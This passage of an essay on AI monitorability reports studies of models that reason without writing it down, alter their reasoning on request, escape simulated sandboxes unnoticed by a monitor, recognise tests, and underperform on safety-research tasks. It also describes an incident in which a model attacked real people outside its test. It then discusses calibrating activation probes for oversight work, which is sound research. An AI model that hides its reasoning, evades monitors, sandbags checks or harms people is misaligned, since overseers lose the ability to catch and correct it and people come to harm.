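The UK AI Security Institute calls a system *monitorable* to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

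One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing down its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

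The institute also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

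OpenAI's own tests support this. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations.

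These results strengthen the case for internal evidence, because a model has to use its activations to work out anything it doesn't write down. But they don't show that a probe can read that reasoning. Current probes have mostly succeeded at tasks like recognizing a request about weapons, which is much easier than following 40 minutes' worth of unwritten mathematics.

### Calibrating a probe when models recognize tests

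Engineers normally measure a probe's catch rate in tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe.

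Whether a model represents a situation as a test can affect internal evidence as well as behaviour. Suppose engineers plant 200 faults in test simulations and the probe catches 180, or 90%, of the programs that exploit them. The generator may have represented nearly all of these as tests, and the probe may partly depend on that representation. If the probe catches only half of such programs in real use, the operator will miss five times as many as the 90% figure suggests. Removing the runs in which the model mentioned a test wouldn't solve the problem. At Mythos 5.2's rate, about eight of the 200 runs would remain, and the model might have represented those as tests without writing it down.

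It would be better to plant the faults in the generator's ordinary work, with its usual prompts, tools and simulation. Engineers could also fit a separate probe to detect whether the generator represents its situation as a test, and compare the probe's scores on planted and real tasks. If the scores differ much, the measured catch rate probably won't hold on the grid.

Even a correct reading of what a generator expects may not predict what it will do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the model attempted an attack on real people outside its test. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An operator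 who could elicit such a belief would still need to limit the generator's permissions to stop it from acting.

The operator should also be careful about asking the generator to improve its own checks. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, cites an OpenAI experiment in which Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when researchers presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matching task as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. But a generator that underperformed in this way while repairing the grid simulation could leave faults in it without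 submitting anything that a verifier would reject. Engineers should therefore have another model or a person attempt the same repairs and compare the results.
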